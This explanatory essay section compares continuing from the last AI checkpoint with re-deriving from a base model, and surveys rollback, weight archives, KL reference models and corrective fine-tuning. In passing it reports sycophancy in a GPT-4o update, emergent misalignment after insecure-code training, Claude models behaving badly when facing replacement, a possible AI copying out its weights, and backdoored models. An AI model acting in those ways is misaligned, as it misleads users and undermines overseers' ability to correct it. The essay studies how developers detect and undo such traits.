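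A company that trains each new assistant from Wren Base restores the base's general knowledge every time. The assistant's support skills are more exposed to drift and accumulated error if it learns them only from answers the previous Wren wrote. Reusing the original human-written examples would avoid this, since stored examples can be copied as exactly as stored weights.

### How side effects add up

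Suppose each round of training also shifts a trait that nobody is monitoring, such as Wren's accuracy on old tax forms. The shift is random, equally likely to be up or down, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

Under sequential fine-tuning, the shifts accumulate, though some cancel. Their variances add, so after 20 rounds the total variance is 20σ² and the typical deviation is √20 × σ, or about 4.5σ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves the equivalent result for individual training steps. Under re-derivation, every release is one round away from the base, so its typical deviation is always σ.

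A company could also continue from the last release but pull it 20 per cent of the way back to a stored model in each round, for instance by penalising departures from that model. Each round then keeps 80 per cent of the old deviation, and so 64 per cent of its variance, and adds new variance of σ². The variance levels off at σ²/0.36, a typical deviation of about 1.7σ.

| Method | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
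|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | σ | 2.2σ | 4.5σ |
| Sequential fine-tuning with a 20% pull back | σ | 1.6σ | 1.7σ |
| Re-derivation from the base | σ | σ | σ |

This comparison favours re-derivation because it assumes that one ordinary round can teach the twentieth release everything it needs. If the company needs one long round to teach 20 rounds' lessons, and side effects grow with the amount of training, that round could also shift the trait by 4.5σ. Re-derivation would still let the company drop obsolete lessons and mix old examples with new ones, but its advantage would be smaller than in the table.

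The comparison also assumes that each shift is independent of the last. Twenty shifts in the same direction would add up to 20σ, while shifts that tended to reverse one another would add up to less than 4.5σ.

### How far models drift in practice

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in turn and measured how its internal response to general maths and code questions changed. With adapters, the squared total change was 40 to 56 per cent of the sum of the squared changes from each round, so later rounds partly undid earlier ones. If that held for 20 rounds, the 4.5σ in the illustration would be about 2.8σ to 3.3σ. The total still grew as the model learned more tasks.

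When Wu instead froze the ordinary weights and stored new lessons in a lookup table built into the model, the response to maths questions changed by about 25 per cent after the first task and then stayed at that level. But the model learned difficult tasks less well, and the stored tasks interfered with one another.

Studies differ on how closely changes in a model's weights resemble a random walk. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), the one layer measured moved only 30 per cent as far late in pretraining as it would have if its steps had been independent. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), large weight matrices followed the random-walk prediction, but they were trained with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights. Both results describe steps within one training run, and changes between successive releases may behave differently.

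The clearest evidence about behaviour concerns refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took two assistants that already refused some harmful requests and trained them on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, tried all six orders, and tested the models on 240 harmful requests. Averaged over the six orders, the models complied with these shares of the requests:

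| Model | Before training | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

In every task order, both models ended up more compliant than they started, so the drift was not a random walk, which would make some lineages safer and others less safe. Compliance did not rise with every task, however. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9 to 57.9 per cent during the final task. Training on science questions weakened Llama's refusals far more when it came last than when it came first, which suggests that earlier training had made them easier to weaken.

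The first task accounted for more than 60 per cent of Llama's total increase and more than 70 per cent of Mistral's. A developer who returned to the original assistant for each new task would therefore still have seen much of the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that one round of harmless training can weaken refusals. Restarting from the base model would help in a different way, because the developer would have to teach refusals again for each release and could do so after teaching the other tasks.

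Losses of skill are less consistent. *RESCUE* (2026) repaired five kinds of error in sequence, starting each repair from the weights left by the last. A Qwen model's average score slipped from 66.63 to 66.25 per cent, but the model lost four points on one reasoning test and gained two on each of two other tests. A Llama model rose from 73 to 76 per cent on one set of maths problems and fell from 48 to 42 on a harder set. Chance side effects would produce a mixture like this, though two lineages are too few to rule out other causes.

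Averages can hide such losses, since learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that models answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the changes they would expect from guessing. In almost 30 combinations of models and training methods in common use, they mostly found low to moderate forgetting, much less than experiments on sequential training had led them to expect. This is good evidence that an ordinary round of post-training does limited damage, but it gives little evidence about the effect of 20 rounds, because they compared each model only with its own starting checkpoint.

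Some apparent losses are also recoverable, as in the relearning experiments and similar cases described in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026). But real losses can be easy to miss. *Thomson* (2026), which describes building new models from post-trained ones, reports that large models tend to lose particular abilities gradually rather than collapse suddenly.

The size of the side effects depends on the training method. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that models trained on a series of tasks by imitating examples forgot earlier tasks badly, while models trained by reinforcement learning largely retained them. *RL's Razor* (2025) explains this by saying that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's answers close to the starting model's, and found that distance from the starting model predicted forgetting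 well. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

Replay, which mixes examples of old skills into the new training data, can greatly reduce forgetting. Gilestro continued training a parent's adapter in each of six generations, using 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of older ones. Accuracy on the first skill rose from 85 to 88 per cent when lineages could avoid merging with one another. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a very small model replayed examples it had generated itself and learned four tasks in turn without forgetting any.

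Direct inheritance therefore doesn't have to make skills decay. But replay is most dependable for skills the developer remembers to include, and Gilestro's lineages were scored on the same six skills they had practised. Traits that nobody is watching, like those in the illustration, are harder to preserve.

### Defects that every descendant of a base inherits

Restarting from the base model discards the side effects of earlier rounds but brings back any flaws the base had. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a base passes to every model made from it, including knowledge, cultural assumptions, memorised private data and any hidden backdoors.

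*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defects can survive identical further training. The study looked at reward models, which score other models' answers during training. When scoring one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, reward models built from Google's Gemma tended to favour words such as "love", while those built from Meta's Llama gave more weight to words such as "freedom". The difference was already present in the pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same human preferences in the same way.

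Some defects do not come from the base model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that one fine-tuned model showed bias on 35.8 per cent of the prompts tested, compared with 17.8 per cent for its base, although the most deeply rooted biases were more likely to match the base's preferences. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. It found that a model's own later checkpoints predicted which questions it would give in on much better than the base did, and that two assistants from the same base gave in on different questions.

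A sequential lineage also starts from a base model, so it begins with the same defects as a re-derived one. It has an advantage only if successive rounds gradually remove them. Suppose Wren Base has a bias of 5σ and each round of training corrects a tenth of the remaining bias. A Wren re-derived from the base would always have about 4.5σ left, plus its own random deviation. After 20 sequential rounds, the original bias would have shrunk to about 0.6σ. The same correction would also limit the buildup of new random shifts in that trait, leaving a typical total error of 2.4σ, compared with 4.6σ under re-derivation.

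In this illustration, sequential fine-tuning does better on a trait that the company measures and keeps correcting, while re-derivation does better on one that it ignores. The company could narrow the gap on the corrected trait by saving all its corrective examples and training on them each time it starts from Wren Base, if one longer round is as effective as 20 short ones.

Drift can also remove a defect by accident. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's original Llama assistant refused 72.4 per cent of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous. After three ordinary rounds of training, it refused only 12.3 per cent. Training a model to stay close to a stored original can preserve such defects. Llama versions trained to keep giving answers like the original's still refused about 75 per cent of the harmless requests, and the equivalent Mistral models still complied with 46.7 per cent of harmful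 requests, close to the original Mistral's rate.

### An experiment to compare the two methods

Several projects have compared continuing from the last checkpoint with restarting from the original model, usually to find the best way to raise a score. In *Interactive Evolution* (2024), restarting in each round beat continuing by an average of 5.37 percentage points. *LLM2LLM* (2024) also found an advantage for restarting. Over ten rounds, it gave 23.75 per cent accuracy on school maths problems, against 14.71 per cent for continuing, but the restarted model had also received about twice as many extra examples. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that started from an already fine-tuned checkpoint performed 96 per cent as well as one that started from the base model.

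Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, found almost no difference between continuing from the last checkpoint and going back to the first. On questions about images, continuing gave 55.7 per cent accuracy and going back gave 55.1. Continuing gave up to 57.2 per cent when they also carried over the internal state of the training software. Developers can mix the two methods. *ABot-ER* (2026) restarted its robot model from the pretrained version after major changes, because what the model had learned under the old rules interfered with the new ones. After minor changes, it continued from an earlier checkpoint.

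These comparisons mostly favour starting again, but they measure success at the task being trained. To find out whether direct inheritance makes drift worse, the accounting company would have to look at what it was not training. It could make 20 successive releases in each of three ways:

- continue from the last release, using only new examples
- continue from the last release, using new examples and a sample of old ones
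- start from Wren Base each time, using all the examples collected so far

The experiment would repeat each lineage perhaps ten times with different random choices, and test every release on skills, refusals and habits that were not used to train or select models. If chance side effects accumulate, the ten sequential lineages should spread further apart with each release, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, while the spread among the re-derived ones should stay constant. If all ten lose refusals in the same way, the cause is systematic in the training. If adding old examples keeps the sequential lineages as close together and as near the desired behaviour as the re-derived ones, direct inheritance need not make drift or accumulated error worse.

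The company should also compare the methods using the same total computation. If each release adds one unit of data, training only on new data takes 20 units of computation over 20 releases, whereas retraining on all the data each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models of three billion weights month by month, continuing their pretraining on 114 collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. They compared these with seven models trained from scratch at intervals of about two years. Models updated only on new pages forgot much of what they had learned from old ones. When half of each month's data came from earlier months and the training steps became smaller over time, the updated models roughly matched the retrained ones at predicting web text, with 2.6 times less computation. The retrained models still did better on some other tests,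 including questions about NumPy, a long-established programming library.

Li and colleagues also repeated their simplest method three times. On general web text from current and future months, the standard deviation between the runs was less than 0.001, on a scale where forgetting of older months was about 0.08. Chance had therefore produced little measured difference between the lineages after 113 updates, which suggests that most of the forgetting was systematic. An average over so much text could still hide many small differences in particular facts, and predicting web text does not test whether an assistant still refuses harmful requests.

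## Undoing acquired traits with rollback, archived checkpoints and reference models

An AI developer with a saved checkpoint can restore an ancestor model's exact weights and redeploy it within a day or so. A dog breeder who learns that a popular sire carried a hereditary disease cannot bring back the breed as it was before him, and can only stop mating affected dogs and wait several generations for the disease to become rare.

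This can make acquired traits much easier to correct in AI lineages than in organisms, but only if the developer notices the trait, has a checkpoint from before it appeared, and is willing to lose what the model has learned since or train it again. Restoring the weights also leaves any copies of the trait in training data or in other models.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic update

Rollback means replacing a model with an earlier checkpoint. The best-documented case is OpenAI's rollback of an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model supported delusions.

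After monitoring early use and internal signals for two days, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

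OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was the new reward based on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's release tests had not caught the model's sycophancy because none of them measured it. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

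This rollback was easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, the previous version had been in service only days earlier, and the flattery was obvious enough that users complained. If Wren 2 started giving wrong answers about a rare tax relief, the accounting company might not find out for months.

The rollback removed the update's work on memory and more recent data along with the flattery. It did not remove the cause, since training another update with the same rewards would probably have produced the same behaviour. OpenAI therefore added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour should be able to block a launch. People had also been rating the flattering model's answers for several days. If OpenAI had later trained on those ratings, it could have passed some of the flattery to a model that never shared the withdrawn model's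 weights.

Developers also roll back models during training, usually for technical reasons. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM model had about 20 sudden jumps in error during pretraining. Each time, its developers returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the data that had triggered it. They lost little work because the fault showed up immediately.

The same approach can work for some faults in behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts misbehaving in response to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models developed this problem consistently. Models mastered the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping at an earlier checkpoint usually avoided the problem while keeping more than 90 per cent of task performance. A developer can do this only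 by saving checkpoints during training and testing them for misbehaviour as well as skill.

### What an archive of old models preserves

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic makes significant use of internally.

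Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping the weights of old models include users who value particular models, research on old models, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. Undoing acquired traits is not among these reasons, but keeping the weights also lets the company bring an old model back.

Storing a model costs far less than running it for the public. Anthropic describes preservation as low-cost, but the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to how many it serves, so it still retires models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

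An archive of checkpoints needs little storage space. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released 68 checkpoints of the largest one. That model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes. If every checkpoint is the same size, the set takes up about 52 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives.

Anthropic has promised to preserve finished models, which already contain whatever they acquired in post-training. The promise does not mention base models or the checkpoints in between. In biological terms, the company has promised to preserve the bodies but has not said whether it will preserve the germline. A developer could reverse a bad update like GPT-4o's with an archive of finished models. But if every release had the fault, which could happen if they all learned it from the same post-training examples,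 the developer would need the base model.

Archives can also fail. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a saving error corrupted the model's latest checkpoint, so the developers had to continue training from one they had kept from 100 steps earlier.

Keeping old weights can be dangerous too. *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, argues that Anthropic should break that promise if a model has dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, because someone might steal the stored weights or an AI system might copy them out. Deleting the model would usually still leave the developer able to correct the lineage, because the developer would want to restore an ancestor from before the dangerous trait appeared. The dangerous model would mainly be useful for finding out what had gone wrong.

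Privacy is a harder problem, because keeping the ancestor can expose deleted data. Suppose a customer asks the accounting company to remove her records from Wren's training, and the company retrains the model without them. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that someone with access to both the old and new models can extract the deleted data more successfully by comparing them. The company would have to guard the old checkpoint closely or delete it, and deleting it would rule out rollback.

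### Retraining from before the bad data

Suppose the accounting company trains Wren on new conversations every month, and discovers in June that March's batch contained hundreds of answers with an out-of-date tax rate. Rolling back to February's checkpoint would remove the error along with everything else Wren learned from March to May. The company could then repeat those three months of training without the bad answers. This would recover the useful lessons, but it would take about three months' worth of training computation, or a year's worth if nobody noticed the error for a year.

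Retraining would not normally produce exactly the model the company would have had without the error, because training involves random choices and small differences in calculation. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes how to remove that difference. During the original training, the developer logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at each step. Later, the developer loads a checkpoint from before the bad data and replays the log without the bad examples. If the hardware and software are the same and calculate consistently, the resulting weights match, bit for bit, those that training without the bad examples would have produced. So far, this has worked only in a small demonstration on an ordinary processor, and doing it across thousands of chips would be much harder.

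*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) presents a method for approximately removing the influence of deleted data. The method returns the model to an earlier training step and trains it from there on the data the developer wants to keep. It has a mathematical guarantee of how far it removes that influence.

Both methods require the developer to identify the bad data, which can be difficult. The Wren that talked to customers in April and May had already learned the wrong tax rate, so its answers from those months probably repeat it. If the company removes only March's bad answers, the retrained model could learn the error again from the later conversations. *Unlearning at Scale* includes a search for near-duplicates and paraphrases. This would catch many of the repeated answers, but it would miss a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

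### How a reference model limits change

Rollback and retraining correct a trait after it appears, whereas a reference model can limit how far a trait spreads during training. It is a stored model that training penalises the new model for departing from. In reinforcement learning, the developer usually trains the new model to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence, which Lo and Zhao used to measure regret, here measures how far the new model's probabilities of giving each answer are from the reference model's. β sets the strength of the penalty. Making an answer more likely than it was in the reference model is worthwhile only until the extra penalty cancels out the extra reward. At that point, the probability of each answer y is:

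π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π is the new model, π_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the answer's reward. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and then scaled to add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as tilting the reference model towards answers with high rewards.

Suppose 1 per cent of Wren Base's answers include an apology, and the reward favours apologies by mistake. Answers with an apology have an r/β of 1, and all others have an r/β of 0. Since exp(1) is about 2.718, the best result for the new model is to apologise with probability:

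(0.01 × 2.718) / (0.01 × 2.718 + 0.99) = 0.027

The trait therefore rises from 1 to 2.7 per cent. If the company runs further rounds with the same reward and keeps Wren Base as the reference, the best result stays at 2.7 per cent, however many rounds there are. If each round uses the last model as its reference instead, the odds of an apology multiply by 2.718 every time:

| Rounds completed | Wren Base always the reference | Last model as the new reference |
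|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% |

Each round moves the model a KL divergence of at most about 0.12 from its reference, so a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might not be alarmed. But after five rounds, the model is about 2.1 away from Wren Base. Replacing the reference five times has the same effect as running one round with a fifth of the original penalty.

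Keeping the original reference also makes the trait easier to undo. The company might discover its mistake after the fifth round and stop rewarding apologies. If it then trains again with Wren Base as the reference, the best-scoring apology rate is 1 per cent, because departing from Wren Base no longer earns a reward. If it uses the latest model as the reference, the best-scoring rate stays at 60 per cent. To get back to 1 per cent, the company would have to penalise apologies as strongly as it had rewarded them, for another five rounds.

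These figures assume that each round of training reaches the best possible result, which real training often does not. The penalty also applies to good traits. If the 1 per cent were correct answers to a difficult kind of tax question, a fixed reference would limit that skill to 2.7 per cent. A fault that is already common in the reference model is also harder to remove. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models, for example, kept their original defects when trained to stay close to a stored original.

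### Why developers reset the reference

Some recent training methods replace the reference model with a newer one, mainly because a fixed reference can stop the model being trained from improving. *ProRL* introduced a method for unusually long reinforcement learning that includes these replacements, and reported that such training could produce reasoning strategies the base model did not find even after many attempts.

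For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. As the model moved away from the reference, the KL penalty could come to dominate the training signal, so that the model changed less and less. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the training software's internal state, mostly when test scores fell sharply or stopped improving.

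The final model outperformed the original by 14.7 per cent on mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. NVIDIA changed several other things between resets, including the data and the rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the resets.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference model for a slightly different reason. Its method trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually increasing how much of that language it uses. An early reference is a poor guide late in training, when nearly all the reasoning is in the new language. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the reset and the KL penalty together, but they did not test which one mattered more.

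Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer a mathematical explanation. If the reference is fixed, the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much. But a weak penalty also lets training make the best answers extremely rare while average reward is still rising. The model then has almost no best answers to learn from, and progress can stall for an exponentially long time. They prove that this can happen even when the base model gives a best answer fairly often.

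With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, because the model only has to improve slightly before the reference moves. For a simplified type of model, Huang and colleagues prove that these small improvements add up to nearly the best possible reward. On most prompts, the model also stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best answer. They point out that DeepSeek's training also uses resets, and that the methods used to train the Kimi models have a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

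The "best" answers in this theory are the ones with the highest reward. If the reward favours apologies, resets help the model learn to apologise just as they would help it learn tax law. Resets are therefore most useful for tasks with reliable checks, such as mathematics, and riskier when the reward comes from customers' ratings.

During one stage of NVIDIA's training, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. Resetting the reference model at that point would have made this behaviour part of the standard for later training. NVIDIA says it instead corrected the problem by changing the reward to penalise answers that did not end properly.

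A fixed reference model works much like a frozen base model. If the developer resets the reference to a newer model, later models have to stay close to a standard that includes acquired traits. A developer can use both approaches. The accounting company could train Wren with a recent reference, so that it keeps improving, and still compare every release with Wren Base on traits that should not change, such as how it handles confidential accounts.

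### Removing an adapter or moving the weights back

If an acquired trait is entirely in an adapter that nobody has merged into the base, the company can remove it by detaching the adapter. This takes almost no work, but it removes everything else the adapter learned too. The company could limit the loss by training separate adapters, such as one for the menus and one for tone, and detaching only the one at fault.

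Weight interpolation moves a model part of the way back to an ancestor:

new weights = (1 − λ) × current weights + λ × ancestor's weights

Setting λ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 is a full rollback. If the ancestor is the base model and the only changes are in an adapter, setting λ to 0.5 is the same as running the adapter at half strength. The method needs no training and very little computation. *K2-Horizon* used a related technique to merge five specialised models into one in a few minutes.

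Interpolation weakens every change since the ancestor, good or bad. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, describe a more selective method. They take a checkpoint from before the bad data and fine-tune it on only that data. The difference between its weights before and after is an estimate of what the bad data did, which they then subtract from the current model:

corrected weights = current weights − α × (checkpoint trained on bad data − checkpoint)

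The number α controls how much to subtract. A simplified example shows how this differs from interpolation. Suppose Wren 1's training moved the weights by 10 units in a direction that improves its skill with menus and by 4 units in a direction that makes it apologise. The figures are invented, and a model's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights:

| Correction | Menu change left | Apology change left |
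|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Full rollback, or detaching the adapter | 0 | 0 |
| Interpolation halfway to Wren Base | 5 | 2 |
| Subtracting an imperfect estimate of the bad examples' effect | 9 | 1 |

Rezaei and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as making a model forget facts about fictional authors, and found that it matched or outperformed other ways of removing data's influence. It worked better with checkpoints from shortly before the bad data, but checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still be useful. The researchers think an older checkpoint gives a cleaner estimate because the current model has already absorbed the data. But like retraining, the method requires the developer to know which examples were bad. The apologies may also come from the same example answers that taught Wren 1 the menus, in which case subtracting the effect of those answers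 would remove both.

A developer can also restore only part of an ancestor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) studied models with hidden malicious behaviour and reset the most affected layers to their original weights before retraining those layers on clean data. Without the reset, the models did not recover properly.

### Corrective fine-tuning

Corrective fine-tuning trains the faulty model further on examples of good behaviour. It doesn't require an ancestor model or a record of the bad data, and it can take very little training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers then fine-tuned it on secure code, and its measured misalignment fell to zero after 30 steps, or 120 examples.

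The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misalignment after 35 steps. But the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully undoing the training that caused it. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The paper notes that its results may not apply to other types of misalignment.

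Later studies partly agree. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 kinds of corrective data in three open models, and found little misalignment afterwards in most combinations. Rao, Gong and colleagues are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). Their Qwen model also seemed to recover after about 40 examples, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. A handful of examples may change a model's style more than anything deeper, so developers should check for this before relying on a quick correction.

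Even long corrective training can leave part of an acquired trait in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then behaved almost perfectly on the standard questions. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code it was first trained on, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

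Correction can also damage useful skills. In one case reported in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), correction lowered a Llama model's average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78. Another fine-tuning method hardly affected the scores, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

The main weakness of corrective fine-tuning in a lineage is that it adds a second acquired trait on top of the first. A successor trained from the corrected weights inherits both, and the relearning experiments suggest that the old trait could return quickly if later training favours it. A checkpoint saved before the trait appeared has no old trait to relearn. The accounting company could reasonably use a few hundred examples to stop Wren 1 apologising, since an occasional relapse would do little harm. If Wren 1 had learned to reveal customers' accounts, going back to Wren Base would be much safer.

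### When restoring an ancestor is not enough

The longer a trait goes unnoticed, the more a company loses by rolling back to remove it. OpenAI lost a few days' use of one update when it rolled back. If a company discovers a fault after a year of monthly releases, a rollback would discard a year of learning, so the company would probably tolerate a fairly serious fault rather than roll back. Customers may also have come to depend on things that only the newer model can do.

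By then, the faulty model may also have descendants. Rolling back Wren 1 does not change a Wren 2 that the company has already trained from it. The same is true if Wren 2 is still in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. The company would have to stop training and start again, or let it finish and correct the result, as OpenAI did by telling GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures.

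Restoring old weights does not remove a faulty model's answers from the training data either. The goblin habit probably outlived the Nerdy personality partly because such answers were reused in training. They can also remain in customer logs, on web pages and in other companies' training sets. A developer can delete its own copies if it recorded which model wrote them, but it cannot delete copies held by others.

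Undoing a trait is hardest when people have already downloaded the model. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or stop them from training new models from the old one. *K2-Horizon*, for example, released 380 checkpoints under a licence that lets people copy and modify them freely. If one had a dangerous trait, taking it off the website would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

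An open model is no easier to recall than an animal that has escaped and bred in the wild, and it may be harder, because its copies do not age or need food. But because so many K2-Horizon checkpoints are public, anyone who finds a fault in one of the models can look for the stage of training at which it appeared and restart from the checkpoint before it, without asking the developer.
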